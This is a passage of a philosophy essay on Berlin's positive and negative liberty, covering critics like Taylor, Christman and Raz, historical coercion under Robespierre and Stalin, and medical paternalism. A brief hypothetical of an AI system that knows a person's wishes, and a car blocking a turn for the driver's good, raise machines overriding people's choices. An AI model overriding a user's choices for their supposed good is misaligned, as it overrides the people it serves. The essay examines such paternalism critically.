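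The doctor might reply that Ruth will thank him later. Berlin found this reply in Johann Gottlieb Fichte, a German philosopher of the generation after Kant, who held that educators must expect their pupils to recognize the reasons only afterwards. Parents rely on this all the time, and they are often right. But if Ruth thanked the doctor in ten years, that would show he had been right about her good, not that she had chosen the station on the day he took the wheel. If he had spent those years teaching her to be grateful, her thanks may not even show that he was right.

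### The inner citadel

Berlin says the wish to follow one's true self has led people in two directions. One is to give up the desires that the world can frustrate. A tyrant can threaten a man's property, his liberty and the people he loves, but if the man has stopped caring about these, the tyrant has no hold on him. Berlin calls this "a strategic retreat into an inner citadel", and he associates it with the Stoics, Buddhist sages and hard times. He suggests that Stoicism was connected to the fall of the independent Greek democracies, and that the same attitude returned in Rome after the end of the Republic and in Germany after the Thirty Years War.

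Berlin grants that self-denial can give people integrity and serenity, but he doubts that it makes them freer. He compares it to curing a wounded leg by cutting it off and then learning to want nothing that requires a leg. Suppose a man wants ten things and a tyrant blocks eight of them, so he can do a fifth of what he wants. If he stops wanting the eight, he can do everything he wants, although the tyrant still blocks the same things. If freedom were the share of a person's wishes that he can fulfil, this man would now be completely free. Berlin adds that the logical end of giving things up in this way is suicide.

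The contented slave's case is worse than the Stoic's, because someone else may have changed the slave's desires, whereas the Stoic changes his own. Berlin imagines a tyrant, or a "hidden persuader" in advertising, who conditions people until they lose their original wishes and embrace the life he has designed for them. They may feel freer than before, as Epictetus, the Stoic philosopher who had been a slave, is said to have felt freer than his master. Berlin says the tyrant has created "the very antithesis of political freedom". This is why he rejects the definition of negative liberty as the ability to do what one wishes, which he attributes to Mill, and instead measures it by the options open to a person.

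Measuring freedom by counting open doors works well for a slave in a locked house. It works less well if a tyrant trains people to want only the life they have and then unlocks every door, so that nobody leaves even though nobody is stopping them. It is hard to believe that Berlin would be satisfied with calling these people free. In the same part of the lecture he sets out, with evident sympathy, Kant's view that "all thought control and conditioning" denies what makes people human. That objection appeals to autonomy, so Berlin seems to need some form of positive liberty to explain what is wrong with this conditioning.

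Crowder (2024), in *Isaiah Berlin and Feminism*, discusses a related complaint by the political theorist Nancy Hirschmann. Hirschmann values negative liberty because it protects the choices women actually make, including ones that feminists dislike, such as staying with a violent partner. Her complaint is that it doesn't require anyone to ask where those choices came from. A woman may stay partly because she has heard all her life that women are naturally the caring sex. Hirschmann wants to be able to say so without letting someone else decide for the woman, which is difficult because any explanation of how a person came by her wishes can also be used as an excuse to ignore them.

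### The rational plan

In Kant's version of the inner citadel, freedom means obeying a law that one gives oneself, and so nobody may make another person happy against his will. Berlin quotes Kant's remark that "Paternalism is the greatest despotism imaginable". Yet some of Kant's followers ended up defending something close to the opposite. Berlin traces this to the other form that the wish for self-direction has taken, in which a person identifies himself with a rational plan.

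This too begins harmlessly. To a schoolboy who doesn't understand it, a theorem is something the teacher forces on him. Once he follows the proof, he cannot wish the theorem to be false, and it stops feeling like an imposition. Similarly, a pianist who has mastered a score no longer finds it an obstacle. The thinkers whom Berlin calls rationalists, from Spinoza to Hegel and Marx, extended the idea to the whole of life. If a man understands why things must be as they are, he will want them to be so, and nothing will frustrate him. Berlin notes that this kind of knowledge only saves people from attempting the impossible and doesn't give them more options. Like the Stoic, they feel better about the options they already had.

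So far the plan concerns one person's mind, but people with separate wills have to live together. Berlin takes up this problem in the section of the lecture called "The Temple of Sarastro". The rationalist holds that every genuine question has one true answer and that true answers cannot contradict one another, so some arrangement must exist that gives each rational person everything he is entitled to. On this view, a free state is one whose laws all rational people would accept. Such laws don't reduce anyone's freedom, since they forbid only what no sane person would want to do. Spinoza could therefore write that children are not slaves, even though their parents coerce them, because the orders they obey are in their own interest.

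But the ruler has to find out which laws these are. He cannot ask everyone about everything all the time, and some people reason badly. Berlin has him argue that consulting his own reason should be enough, since reason is the same in all minds. On this argument, anyone who objects to the result is to that extent irrational, so the ruler need not count the objection. If a judge sends the objector to prison, the sentence shows that he failed to listen to his own reason, so he cannot complain of a lack of freedom. The argument makes it impossible for anyone to show the ruler that he is wrong. Rousseau's lawgiver had to put his proposals to a vote, but Berlin's ruler can do without the assembly because he already knows how the people would vote if they were rational.

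Fichte thought that most people were not yet rational and couldn't understand the purposes of those who were making them so. He concluded that "compulsion is also a kind of education" and that no one has rights against reason. Berlin finds the same attitude in Auguste Comte, the French founder of positivism, who asked why anybody should allow free thinking in morals or politics when they don't allow it in chemistry or biology. Berlin replies "Why indeed?", since Comte would have a point if politics had answers of the same kind as chemistry. At the start of the lecture, Berlin says that where people agree about ends, only questions of means are left, and "experts or machines" could settle those.

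Sarastro is the wise high priest in Mozart's *The Magic Flute*, who keeps the heroine, Pamina, in his temple for her own good. Berlin uses his name for a despotism of the best and wisest that "turns out to be identical with freedom". The comparison is a little unfair, because Sarastro tells Pamina directly that he will not set her free.

### Whether all good things fit together

The rational plan requires all of everyone's true purposes to be compatible with one another. Berlin thought that belief in this compatibility, more than any other belief, was responsible for "the slaughter of individuals on the altars of the great historical ideals". If a perfect arrangement exists in which nobody's true purposes conflict, no present sacrifice is too great to achieve it. Strictly speaking, it isn't even a sacrifice, because anything a person must give up for the arrangement is something his true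 self never wanted.

Berlin denied that such an arrangement exists. Justice conflicts with generosity, and public loyalties conflict with private ones. In his view, even perfectly good and rational people would face these conflicts. Crowder calls this view value pluralism. It holds that there are many basic human goods and no common scale for measuring them all, and that a person who chooses one may lose another for which nothing fully compensates her. The woman with the dying father faces such a choice. If she stays, she loses the job and the life she would have had abroad, even if she is sure that staying was right. No "slide rule", in Berlin's phrase, could show that the loss was only apparent.

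Berlin concludes that people value the freedom to choose so highly because they have to choose between ends like these. That may be true, but it supports freedom less than he seems to think. Somebody must weigh one good against another, but it doesn't follow that each person should do it for himself. A government could weigh them and give freedom a low place. Berlin himself says that most people at most times have been willing to give up much of their liberty for security, status, prosperity or rewards in the next world.

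The objection to the impersonation does not depend on pluralism. Even if one diet is best for everybody, a man who ordered steak did not order sardines. Believing in a single right answer also doesn't commit anyone to using force. Kant thought that reason gives everyone the same moral law, but that nobody could understand it on another's behalf. Pluralism does make it harder for a ruler to claim that he can find out people's ends by consulting his own reason. If Ruth's values could reasonably differ from the doctor's, he has to ask her what they are.

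### What Berlin concedes

Berlin valued positive liberty, though readers have often taken him to be its enemy. Hirschmann writes that he tried to toss it into the "dustbin". Crowder replies that he regarded it as a fundamental human value, and the lecture supports Crowder. In it, Berlin says that what positive liberty offers has "an equal right to be classed among the deepest interests of mankind", and he places it at the heart of the demands for self-government in the most just public movements of his time. He also does not think negative liberty should always take priority. He defends compulsory schooling and bans on public executions as curbs on freedom that prevent something worse.

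Berlin also admits that the same trick works with negative liberty, a concession that at first seems more damaging. He says that people can perform it "just as easily" by redefining the person others must not interfere with. A jailer could define freedom as non-interference, then claim that the prisoner's real self has no wish to leave. On that view, the locked door does not restrict the prisoner's freedom. The trouble therefore lies in replacing the actual person with an imaginary one, which a theorist can do with either definition of freedom.

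Berlin directs his warning at positive liberty because he thinks it has in fact "lent itself more easily" to the trick, since the idea of mastering oneself already suggests a person divided in two. Someone who holds that freedom means self-mastery already has the idea of a higher self, which the jailer has to invent. Berlin presents this as a fact about history and psychology, and says the steps that led from Kant to the rule of experts were, "if not logically valid", at least "historically and psychologically intelligible". So a person can believe in positive liberty and stop before the fourth step, as later defenders such as Charles Taylor and John Christman have tried to do. Berlin's lecture can't settle whether people who believed in positive liberty have in practice been quicker to coerce, which is a question for historians.

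Two claims remain after these concessions, and they need different support. The first is that nobody may infer what a person has chosen from what he would choose if he were wiser. This is a point of logic, so it applies to any ruler, doctor or machine, whatever definition of freedom is in use. It also means that whoever compels a person cannot excuse it by saying he lost no freedom, and must show that the gain was worth the loss. The second is that people who think of freedom as self-mastery will be more tempted to make this inference. This is a prediction about behaviour, which examples can support or count against.

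Even the logical point applies only to people who deny that they are coercing. Suppose a family locks a heroin addict in a house for three months against his will, and he comes out able to run his own life. If the family admits that he didn't choose this, and says they took away three months of his freedom to give him thirty years of it, Berlin can't accuse them of impersonation. He himself says that coercion for one's own good "may enlarge the scope of my liberty". But a ruler who reasoned as honestly as this family could still coerce a great many people.

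Berlin needs a separate limit on honest coercion, and he proposes frontiers that nobody may cross, whoever governs and however good the reasons. His examples of crossing them are extreme, such as declaring a man guilty without trial or ordering children to denounce their parents. The addict's family have done nothing of that kind. Berlin says that where to draw the line in ordinary cases is "a matter of argument, indeed of haggling".

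## Positive liberty without coercion

Berlin allowed that someone could believe in positive liberty and still refuse to compel anyone in its name. Several philosophers have since tried to show which of the five steps to reject. The choice matters because people with fewer scruples can still use the steps before the rejected one. If Ruth's doctor agrees not to grab the wheel but still believes he knows what she really wants, he will probably look for some other way to get her to the station.

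### Whose freedom?

Gerald MacCallum, an American philosopher, argued in *Negative and Positive Freedom* (1967) that Berlin had misdescribed the whole dispute. In his view, there is only one concept of freedom, and every claim about it has three parts: someone is free *from* something *to do or become* something. People often leave out a part because the context supplies it. "Free beer" is beer that people may drink without having to pay. "Freedom from hunger" also leaves out a part, since a man on hunger strike doesn't need anyone to free him from his hunger. People who use the phrase want everyone to be free from economic and political barriers to getting enough food.

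On this view, the two camps differ over how to fill in the three places. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this to the smoker in the car. Someone who calls her free means that the whole woman, craving included, faces no outside obstacle to driving wherever she likes. Someone who calls her unfree means that the rational woman, who wants to keep her appointment, can't do so because of her craving. They disagree about who the agent is and what counts as an obstacle. MacCallum compared this to saying first that an apple is to the left of an orange, and then that the apple's seeds are to the left of the orange's seeds, where "to the left of" means the same thing both times.

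The danger Berlin described lies mainly in who counts as the "someone" who is free. The five steps begin with Ruth's freedom and end with the freedom of a hypothetical, rational Ruth, but they sound like one continuous argument because both are called Ruth. The change happens at the second step, where only the higher self counts as the person. Anyone who has to fill in all three places must make that change explicit.

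MacCallum also examined the claim that restraining a man can make him free. Suppose Smith walks everywhere in a town that has no pedestrian crossings and gives cars right of way. The town then paints crossings, gives pedestrians right of way on them and forbids people to cross anywhere else. Smith can no longer cross where he likes, but he can now cross without giving way to cars. The rule restrains him in one respect and frees him in another, and we can say so without a theory of his real self. Claire's flood levy can work in the same way.

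The doctor who steers Ruth to the station has to make the stranger claim that he isn't really restraining her, because he is helping her do what she would want if she were sensible. MacCallum's method is to ask what she can no longer do, which here is buy cigarettes. He saw two main ways of explaining such a loss away: either the activity is too minor to count, or nobody could ever really want to do it. Ruth would reject both explanations. The doctor might still be justified in taking the wheel, but MacCallum warned that people tend to confuse whether an interference is legitimate with whether it is an interference at all.

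MacCallum's three places only expose the switch, however. A ruler who openly says that by "the citizen" he means the nation has filled them in correctly, and he may be just as dangerous as before. MacCallum did not argue that the switch is always wrong. He called the doctor's kind of claim "arguable", noted that Plato had argued for it, and left others to assess the arguments about what a person is. He even gave some respectable reasons for thinking of the self as wider than the individual, since families and nations partly make people who they are. He also thought Berlin had been too quick to say that colonial peoples who prefer a local tyrant are confusing freedom with status.

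Some philosophers also doubt that every claim about freedom has this form. Berlin replied in 1969 that a man struggling against his chains may simply want to be rid of them, with no further aim. That objection seems answerable, because the chains stop him from doing many things whether or not he has thought about them. Skinner makes a more serious objection in *A Third Concept of Liberty*, where he denies that one formula covers all talk of freedom. He thinks Berlin was right to see two rival ideas if positive liberty means self-realization. On that view, a person is free only once she has fulfilled her potential. The smoker might have no internal or external obstacles left and still not have fulfilled that potential.

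### Being wrong about what one wants

Charles Taylor, a Canadian philosopher and former student of Berlin's, defended an idea of this kind in *What's wrong with negative liberty* (1985, first published in 1979). He called negative liberty an "opportunity-concept" because it depends only on what is open to a person. He contrasted this with an "exercise-concept", under which people are free only to the extent that they have effectively shaped their own lives. He complained that critics of positive liberty usually have a caricature in mind, typically the official theory of communist states.

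Taylor argued that we can't say how free people are without judging which of their purposes are important. He compared London with Albania, which had few traffic lights but whose communist government had banned religion. If a Londoner stops at ten red lights a day and an Albanian believer misses one service a week, the Londoner is blocked 3,650 times a year and the Albanian 52 times. Nobody believes this makes Albania the freer country, because worship is central to some people's lives and a minute's wait at a junction is trivial.

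A defender of negative liberty can accept that much. Berlin himself wrote, in a footnote to his lecture, that the extent of a man's freedom depends partly on how important his options are in his plan of life. But Taylor went on to argue that people rank their desires as well as their options, and sometimes see one of their own desires as an obstacle. One of his examples is a man whose spiteful remarks are ruining a relationship he values. The man would lose nothing of himself if the spite disappeared. When he gives in to it, nobody is stopping him from doing anything, but he can sensibly say that something stands between him and what he cares about.

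If people can have desires that get in their way, they may have some they haven't noticed. In *Charles Taylor Against The Negative Sense Of Freedom*, Askland explains how Taylor used this to argue against the idea that each person is the final authority on his own freedom, whom nobody else can "second-guess". Taylor thought a person could be infallible about what he wants only if there were nothing to be right or wrong about.

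Taylor concedes a good deal to the reasoning Berlin attacked. He accepts that freedom is self-mastery and that some of a person's desires are less truly his than others, but he tries to avoid the third step, the claim that other people may know better. He argues that people differ in what would fulfil them, so although a friend who knows someone well may have wise advice for him, no official body could have a doctrine or technique for putting everyone right.

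That is a good argument against a ministry of self-realization, but it depends on a premise close to Berlin's pluralism. It won't move a minister who thinks that fulfilled people all live in much the same way. It also protects people only from officials, and not from those close to them, such as the many husbands who have been sure they knew what their wives really wanted. An AI system that has read someone's messages for ten years would also be more like the friend than the ministry.

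The idea of an exercise-concept offers better protection. If freedom consists in directing one's own life, then being directed by someone else cannot count as freedom. A friend who claps a hand over the spiteful man's mouth may save the dinner, but the man has not mastered his spite. So the fifth step fails for that evening, even if the friend is completely right about what the man most wants. A month of enforced silence might still cure him, and Taylor's account gives no reason to rule this out.

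Askland objects that Taylor conflates political and personal freedom. Evaluating the right to vote in Taylor's way would mean studying every possible self-deception of the voters, such as a sense of futility caused by the sheer number of ballots. Askland thinks political freedom can be a fairly simple list of actions that nobody may block, even if some of the people who have it are in no condition to use it. A believer in positive liberty could also separate the two, agreeing that the smoker is unfree in a way that matters to her but denying that this gives the government a reason to act. But people who care about self-direction tend to want the government to do something, even if it only pays for a clinic.

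### Where a desire came from

Christman (1991), in *Liberalism and Individual Positive Freedom*, tries to remove the danger earlier by judging freedom by how a person came to have her desires, without any view of what a free person would want. Christman describes a woman whose culture taught her to be a subservient wife, however her husband treated her. She moves to a place where women have many other opportunities. Her husband abuses her but tells her that she can leave whenever she likes, and she stays because she wants to. Only her own desires keep her there, so a theorist who counts only external restraints must call her free. Berlin's measure has the same problem with people whom a tyrant has trained to stay where they are.

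For Christman, a desire is autonomous if it meets four conditions:

- the person was in a position to reflect on how the desire developed;
- she did not resist its development, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it;
- her lack of resistance was not due to something that inhibits reflection, such as drugs or emotional stress (unless she had freely chosen to expose herself to it);
- her judgments about it, and the desires she ends up with, are minimally rational, meaning that they involve no obvious inconsistency.

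None of these conditions depends on what the desire is for, so philosophers call the account content-neutral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies it to a Muslim woman who embraces the strict doctrines of her family and community. She is unfree if they brought her to want this life by indoctrination or deceit. She is free if she knew of other reasonable ways to live, could really have taken them up, and weighed them rationally, even if her life looks subservient to outsiders. A law that made her dress differently would not change how she came to want to dress as she does. On this account, forcing her to act one way rather than another "can never make her more free".

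Christman thus rejects the second step as Fichte would have understood it. The free person is the actual one, with whatever values she has, even bad ones, provided that she came by them in the right way. Christman compares someone who does wrong deliberately with someone who does the same wrong on a hypnotist's orders, and says that the first has something of great value that the second lacks, the ability to govern himself. He adds that philosophers still dispute whether morality is about maximizing utility or about the rational will, but people judge whether someone acted freely without waiting for them to agree.

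He also answers the third step. To overrule someone for being irrational in his minimal sense, an outsider would have to know the structure of her beliefs and desires better than she does, which he considers a "practical impossibility". This is too hasty, since the smoker's passenger knows that her desires conflict because she told him. An outsider may even be better placed than she is. Colburn (2015), in *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective*, proposes that a preference is authentic if it has no covert explanation. If Ruth's taste for cigarettes depends on an influence that she can't see, somebody else will have to point it out.

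Her doctor can use this, and he no longer needs to mention her rational self. He can say that she enjoys smoking only because of advertisements she saw when she was fourteen, and that she would have resisted them if she had understood how they worked. He may well be right, but discrediting her wish to smoke doesn't show what she wants instead. Without the advertisements, Ruth might have taken up cigars. Nothing in the history of her smoking shows that she has chosen the station, so he still hasn't reached the fourth step.

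Christman's account rules out the claim that a forced choice is really the person's own, but it is weaker against someone who forces people to reflect. Suppose the authorities take the woman from the strict community away for a month of compulsory seminars on other ways to live, and then let her go home. They haven't told her what to choose. They could say that she can now reflect better on her desires, so whatever she chooses will be more fully hers, and by Christman's conditions they might be right. They could then defend forcing her to reflect as a way of making her free, which is the kind of argument Berlin warned about.

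Like the pursuit of ideal autonomy, this kind of compulsion has no obvious stopping point, since very few people's upbringing would pass the test. Christman assumes adults whose childhoods were not manipulative, and admits that this assumption is "highly artificial". He sees a similar problem with requiring free people to have good evidence for their beliefs, because a better-informed action would then always be freer than a less informed one, and any line between free and unfree would be hazy.

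Christman thinks his account deals with the contented slave better than negative liberty does. He says that if a slave stopped wanting to leave only because of her chains, the chains still restrain the desires she formed freely before, and she is no freer for having adjusted. *What (If Anything) is Wrong with Positive Liberty?*, an article in *Critical Review*, similarly concludes that Berlin's worries may be reasonable about any concept of liberty but are not compelling against positive liberty in particular.

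Christman's account does not always treat confinement as a loss of freedom, though. He imagines a Tibetan monk who has spent years meditating in one room and will never want to leave it. If someone chains the door, Christman says, the monk's freedom is unaffected. But the monk may later change his mind, and then whoever chained the door will decide whether he gets out. Theorists of negative liberty count the chains as a loss of freedom from the first day, which seems wiser. Christman's view could also help a jailer justify holding a prisoner by claiming that the prisoner has no real wish to leave.

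### Options worth having

Joseph Raz, a legal and political philosopher, thought that a person could form her desires impeccably and still lack autonomy, because she might have nothing worthwhile to choose. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he describes an autonomous person as part author of her own life. She needs certain mental abilities, independence from coercion and manipulation, and an adequate range of options. Raz imagines a man who has fallen into a pit with enough food to survive. Nobody interferes with him, and he can choose when to eat and whether to scratch his ear, but he has no control over anything that matters. Dimova-Cookson writes that Raz's idea of liberty "straddles this divide" between negative and positive.

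Raz also held that autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue good things. A government that cares about autonomy should therefore support many good ways of life, but need not keep bad ones available. This brings Raz closer than Christman to the rulers Berlin feared, because somebody has to judge which options are good. In MacCallum's terms, the judgment now concerns what a person is free *to do*. If a council decides that smoking is worthless, it can close the tobacco shop and say that Ruth has lost nothing of value, as long as she has plenty of other good ways to spend an evening.

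Raz does not take the fifth step, where compulsion becomes liberation. Part of his case is that criminal punishment is a crude tool. Prison prevents a man from doing one bad thing by preventing him from doing almost everything, and Raz saw no practical way to take away only the bad option. This argument is weaker when the tools are more precise. A car that refused to make one particular turn would take away one option and leave the rest.

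Raz also objected that coercion subjects one person's will to another's and so expresses domination and disrespect. Using more precise tools doesn't remove this objection. Ruth could reasonably resent a car that blocked a single turn for her own good, perhaps more than she would resent a general smoking ban that applied to her neighbours too. But the insult is only one consideration, and someone who thinks the car will save her life may decide that it is worth insulting her.

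Raz comes closest to a principled barrier against coercion. He argues that nobody can make another person autonomous, because being autonomous means running one's own life, so other people can do little more than secure the background conditions. The fifth step is then false by definition, since a person whom others compel is not running her life in that respect. Taylor's exercise-concept gives the same protection and has the same gap, because coercion can still help secure the background conditions. Raz accepted that a state may tax people to give others decent options, and compulsory schooling secures some of the conditions for the children it compels. Three months of confinement might do the same for an addict. Raz's principle doesn't settle how much coercion such conditions justify, which depends on the coercion's drawbacks and results.

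### Taking choices at face value

Ruth has not asked anyone to investigate her taste for cigarettes, and some liberals think that investigating it is already a kind of disrespect. On this view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects with the philosopher Ian Carter, respecting people means looking at them from the outside and taking their choices at face value. Its supporters know that people have phobias and unhappy childhoods, but they deliberately ignore this when deciding how to treat adults. A librarian shows this kind of respect when she lends a book on witchcraft without asking why the reader wants it. If she first asks whether the reader's interest is authentic, she fails to show it, even if she then lends the book.

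This stops the reasoning before anyone has divided the person in two, but it also rules out much that defenders of positive liberty hoped to keep. A state could promote Christman's kind of freedom without forcing a choice on anyone, such as by subsidizing unusual activities so that people have more real alternatives. But it would pay for this with taxes, and the people it considers insufficiently autonomous might have preferred to spend the money on something else. Some liberals therefore object even to subsidies as paternalistic. Many would make an exception for children and have schools teach them to think for themselves, while others reply that parents have the right to decide how their children learn.

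Taking choices at face value can be a poor way of taking people seriously. The wife in Christman's example says that she wants to stay, and an outsider who respects her in this way must accept her answer, even if the people around her spent twenty years making sure she would give it.

Officials can act on what they did without overruling her. MacCallum remarks in a footnote that even advocates of negative freedom would presumably accept freeing Smith by restraining somebody else. The police can arrest the husband for hitting her, the courts can punish relatives who hide her passport, and the town can open a shelter to any woman who comes. None of this requires an official to decide whether her wish to stay is authentic. These measures won't undo what she learned as a child, and she may never go to the shelter. Someone who cares about how her desires arose will want to visit her and talk about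 it, which seems fine as long as she can turn them away.

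## Where people have been coerced in the name of freedom

Berlin predicted that people who think of freedom as self-mastery will be more tempted to coerce others. A case supports him only if a ruler used this reasoning, coerced people, and would probably have coerced them less without it. Many rulers praised true freedom while imprisoning their opponents, but that proves little, because rulers who want to imprison opponents will use whatever language is popular. Testing the prediction also requires comparing these rulers with people who held the same idea of freedom in quieter circumstances and with people who rejected it.

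### Robespierre and the enemies of the people

By February 1794, Robespierre was the dominant figure on the committee that governed revolutionary France. In *On the Moral and Political Principles of Domestic Policy*, a speech to the National Convention on 5 February, he tried to explain why a government devoted to liberty was ruling by terror. He accepted that terror was the method of despots, but said that his government resembled theirs only as a hero's sword resembles that of a tyrant's henchman. He called his government "liberty's despotism against tyranny".

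According to the editor's introduction to Robespierre's speech in Fordham University's online sourcebook, the revolutionary tribunal in Paris had executed 269 people and acquitted 190 in the previous five months, and 5,434 more were in the city's prisons awaiting trial. The judges were still acquitting about four in ten of the people they tried, and Robespierre complained about "the quibbles of the courtroom". In June the Convention deprived defendants of lawyers, and executions rose steeply.

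One remark in the speech comes close to the reasoning Berlin attacked. Robespierre said that everyone carries the laws of eternal justice in his heart, including "the tyrant who denies them". He could have gone on to argue that executing a royalist fulfilled the royalist's own deepest wish. Instead he said that "the only citizens in the Republic are the republicans", and that royalists were strangers or enemies. He said the government should lead the people by reason and use terror on the people's enemies. Rousseau's citizen is forced to be free as a member of the community, but Robespierre put his victims outside it and claimed to protect everyone else's freedom.

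The doctrine probably had more influence on who counted as an enemy. Robespierre held that the Republic rests on virtue, meaning putting the public interest before one's own, and that "what is corruptive is counter-revolutionary". Anyone who opposed the government could therefore seem to lack virtue, and so to be no part of the people. He described two hostile factions, one urging the Convention to be weak and the other urging it to commit excesses, both working for the triumph of tyranny. He added that a false revolutionary opposes energetic measures, then exaggerates them if he can't block them. So a deputy could be considered a traitor for wanting either fewer arrests or more, and nothing he said would count as evidence against the theory.

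Robespierre himself blamed the war. France was fighting most of its neighbours and had rebels at home. He said that if the Republic had only calm waters to cross, "the whole development of our theory would end here", with confidence in the people and severity towards the government. He had a point, since governments with no theory of true freedom have also killed suspected traitors during an invasion. But executions in Paris kept rising that summer while French armies were winning, and an invasion gives a government much more reason to fear spies than people who ask for mercy. The Revolution would probably have executed people without the doctrine, though moderates might have been safer.

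### Soviet freedom

Soviet leaders also said they offered a truer freedom than liberal countries did. Stalin told the American newspaperman Roy Howard in 1936 that personal liberty means little to a hungry man without work, and that real liberty exists only where nobody exploits anyone else. The constitution his government adopted that year guaranteed freedom of speech, the press and assembly "in conformity with the interests of the working people". The Communist Party decided what those interests were, so a worker who criticized the Party was by definition not using the freedom the constitution protected.

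The Soviet state also claimed to remake people by force. Between 1931 and 1933 prisoners dug a canal from the White Sea to the Baltic, largely with hand tools, and thousands of them died. Official writers described the work as "reforging" criminals into useful citizens. Of the political cases, this is the closest to Fichte's idea that compulsion is a kind of education.

The largest Soviet killings did not depend on a claim to be freeing people. In July 1937 a secret Soviet police order gave each region a quota, in total about 76,000 people to shoot and 193,000 to send to camps, and the leadership later raised the numbers. The order targeted former rich peasants, criminals and "anti-Soviet elements", and the officials who issued it did not claim to be liberating them. Because the order was secret, they were not trying to persuade the public, so it is better evidence of their reasons than the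 constitution. Talk of true freedom may have mattered more in public, where it let Soviet officials and their admirers abroad call a censored press free.

### Green's factory laws and Mill's barbarians

Thomas Hill Green, an Oxford philosopher, believed in positive liberty and wanted the state to act on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Hill Green* dates his best-known lecture on it, given as part of his work for the Liberal party, to 1881. Parliament had been limiting what employers and workers could agree to, and some liberals objected that a free man may sell his labour on any terms he likes.

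Green, in *Liberal Legislation and Freedom of Contract*, replied that freedom of contract is valuable only as a means. He defined true freedom as the power of all members of society alike "to make the best of themselves". A man who agrees to work in an unventilated factory damages his health and so reduces that power. The state may therefore forbid the agreement, just as it treats a contract of slavery as void. It may also make parents educate their children, because someone without elementary knowledge is "as effectually crippled as by the loss of a limb". Green preferred that people do these things voluntarily, but until they did, he thought the law had to secure the health and knowledge necessary for "real freedom".

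That sounds like the last of Berlin's five steps, but Green skipped the step before it. He never said that the worker had secretly chosen the ventilated factory, and he openly called the laws a "manifold interference with freedom of contract". His case for them is much like the case for Claire's flood levy. A worker who insists on fresh air may lose his place to one who doesn't, so they may all want a rule that none of them can get by bargaining alone. *On Forcing Individuals to be Free*, a study of Green's theory, defends him on different grounds. It answers Berlin's charge that Green's idea of freedom justifies an oppressive society by arguing that Green based the idea on a unitary self, with no higher part entitled to rule the rest.

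Green believed in a limit on what the state could do. Religion & Liberty Online's *Positive Freedom and Paternal Government* quotes his objection to "paternal government", that morality consists in "the disinterested performance of self-imposed duties". A government can't impose a self-imposed duty, so it can only maintain the conditions in which people might take one on. Raz later relied on a similar thought about autonomy. Both versions have the same gap, because a reformer can count many things as conditions. Green, a temperance campaigner, thought the law could restrict the sale of alcohol on the ground that drink keeps people from making the best of themselves.

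Still, Green's doctrine led to factory inspectors and school attendance officers, and voters who disliked the laws could elect people to repeal them. Green wanted more people to have the vote and rejected the property qualification that Mill favoured, although he lagged behind Mill on votes for women.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Mill with Constant among the theorists whom scholars usually class as defenders of negative liberty, and Green with Rousseau, Hegel and Marx among the critics of that tradition. Yet it was Mill, not Green, who wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that "despotism is a legitimate mode of government in dealing with barbarians", provided that the ruler aims at their improvement and achieves it. The remark had a practical application, since Mill had worked for thirty-five years for the East India Company, which governed much of India until 1858.

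Mill called the arrangement despotism and did not say that the people under it had chosen it or that it made them free, so Berlin could not accuse him of impersonation here. Mill limited non-interference to people who can improve through free and equal discussion, and in practice the rulers would judge when a people had reached that stage. Robespierre similarly kept his promise of liberty to all citizens by declaring that royalists were not citizens. Neither man needed a theory of the true self to exclude people from liberty, and someone governed by force for his own improvement might not care much that his ruler had described the situation accurately.

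### Patients who choose badly

Doctors and medical ethicists still openly use freedom to justify coercion. A doctor must normally get a patient's informed consent, and the usual reason is respect for the patient's autonomy. In *Forced to be free* (2012), Neil Levy (not the Levy who wrote about Constant) uses the same reason to argue for putting pressure on patients. He thinks people reason so badly under stress that leaving them to decide alone often defeats their own purposes, and that some "mild coercion" would "actually increase their autonomy".

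One fault Levy describes is the way people discount the future. Suppose a patient dreads needles, so that a blood test causes her 50 points of misery but brings 100 points of benefit ten days later. Psychologists often model impatience by dividing the value of a future event by 1 + *kD*, where *D* is the delay in days and *k* measures how impatient the person is. If *k* is 0.2 and the test is thirty days off, the needle counts as 50/7, or about 7, and the benefit as 100/9, or about 11, so she makes the appointment. On the day itself, the needle counts as the full 50 and the benefit as 100/3, or about 33, so she goes home. If she discounted the future by a constant percentage each day, the ratio between the two would stay the same and she would not change her mind. Levy argues that someone who keeps reversing her plans like this does not rule herself, even though nobody else rules her.

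Other faults give people a false picture of their situation. Levy describes an experiment in which people listened to messages through heavy static that they could clear by pressing a button. Smokers pressed it less often than non-smokers when the message linked smoking to cancer, and more often when it disputed the link. People also overestimate how long a misfortune will make them unhappy, so a patient with gangrene may refuse an amputation because she wrongly expects to be permanently miserable.

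Levy proposes that hospitals employ specialists who know about these errors. They could tell a patient that they think she will regret her choice, or require her to meet people who chose each way. A compulsory cooling-off period could follow her decision. By Berlin's definition much of this isn't coercion, since a specialist who argues with a patient doesn't stop her from doing anything, though a compulsory delay does stop her for a while. Levy would also let hospitals put obstacles, such as several counselling sessions, in the way of a patient who wants to withdraw from an operation she agreed to, especially if she accepted the obstacles in advance. As a less coercive alternative, he suggests that staff avoid drawing attention to the option to withdraw. But this works by keeping her from thinking about something she might want to do, so someone who cares about autonomy ought to like it less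 than the counselling.

In Levy's scheme, the patient always makes the final decision, even if the staff are fairly sure that her choice conflicts with her own values. He distinguishes his proposal from Rousseau's by this safeguard and by its promotion of each patient's own idea of a good life. It isn't clear that his argument justifies the safeguard. If consent matters only because it protects autonomy, and a bias is making the patient act against her own values, then overruling her might also increase her autonomy. Levy says that deciding for a patient by the doctor's values would be rule by another, but in this case the doctor would be applying the patient's values. A sympathetic commentator in the same journal urged him to go further, and doubted that a patient's present preferences should settle the decision.

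Narveson, in *Comment on Levy's 'Forced to be free'*, thinks Levy misunderstands why liberals reject paternalism. Levy says they reject it because each person is usually the best judge of how to pursue her own good. If that were the reason, evidence that people judge badly would weaken the case against paternalism. Narveson replies that outsiders have no authority to override someone's preference about her own life, and that this is "a moral position" which doesn't depend on who knows best. He also doubts that there is a settled limit on how steeply a rational person may discount the future. Levy answered that people's values are fairly stable, so others can infer them from behavior.

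Narveson's position protects the patient however poor her reasoning is, which is its great advantage over Levy's. But it doesn't settle what her doctor should do about the blood test. She had wanted the test for a month, then for ten minutes she didn't, and both preferences were her own. Her doctor can't go wrong by reminding her that she had wanted it and then letting her leave.

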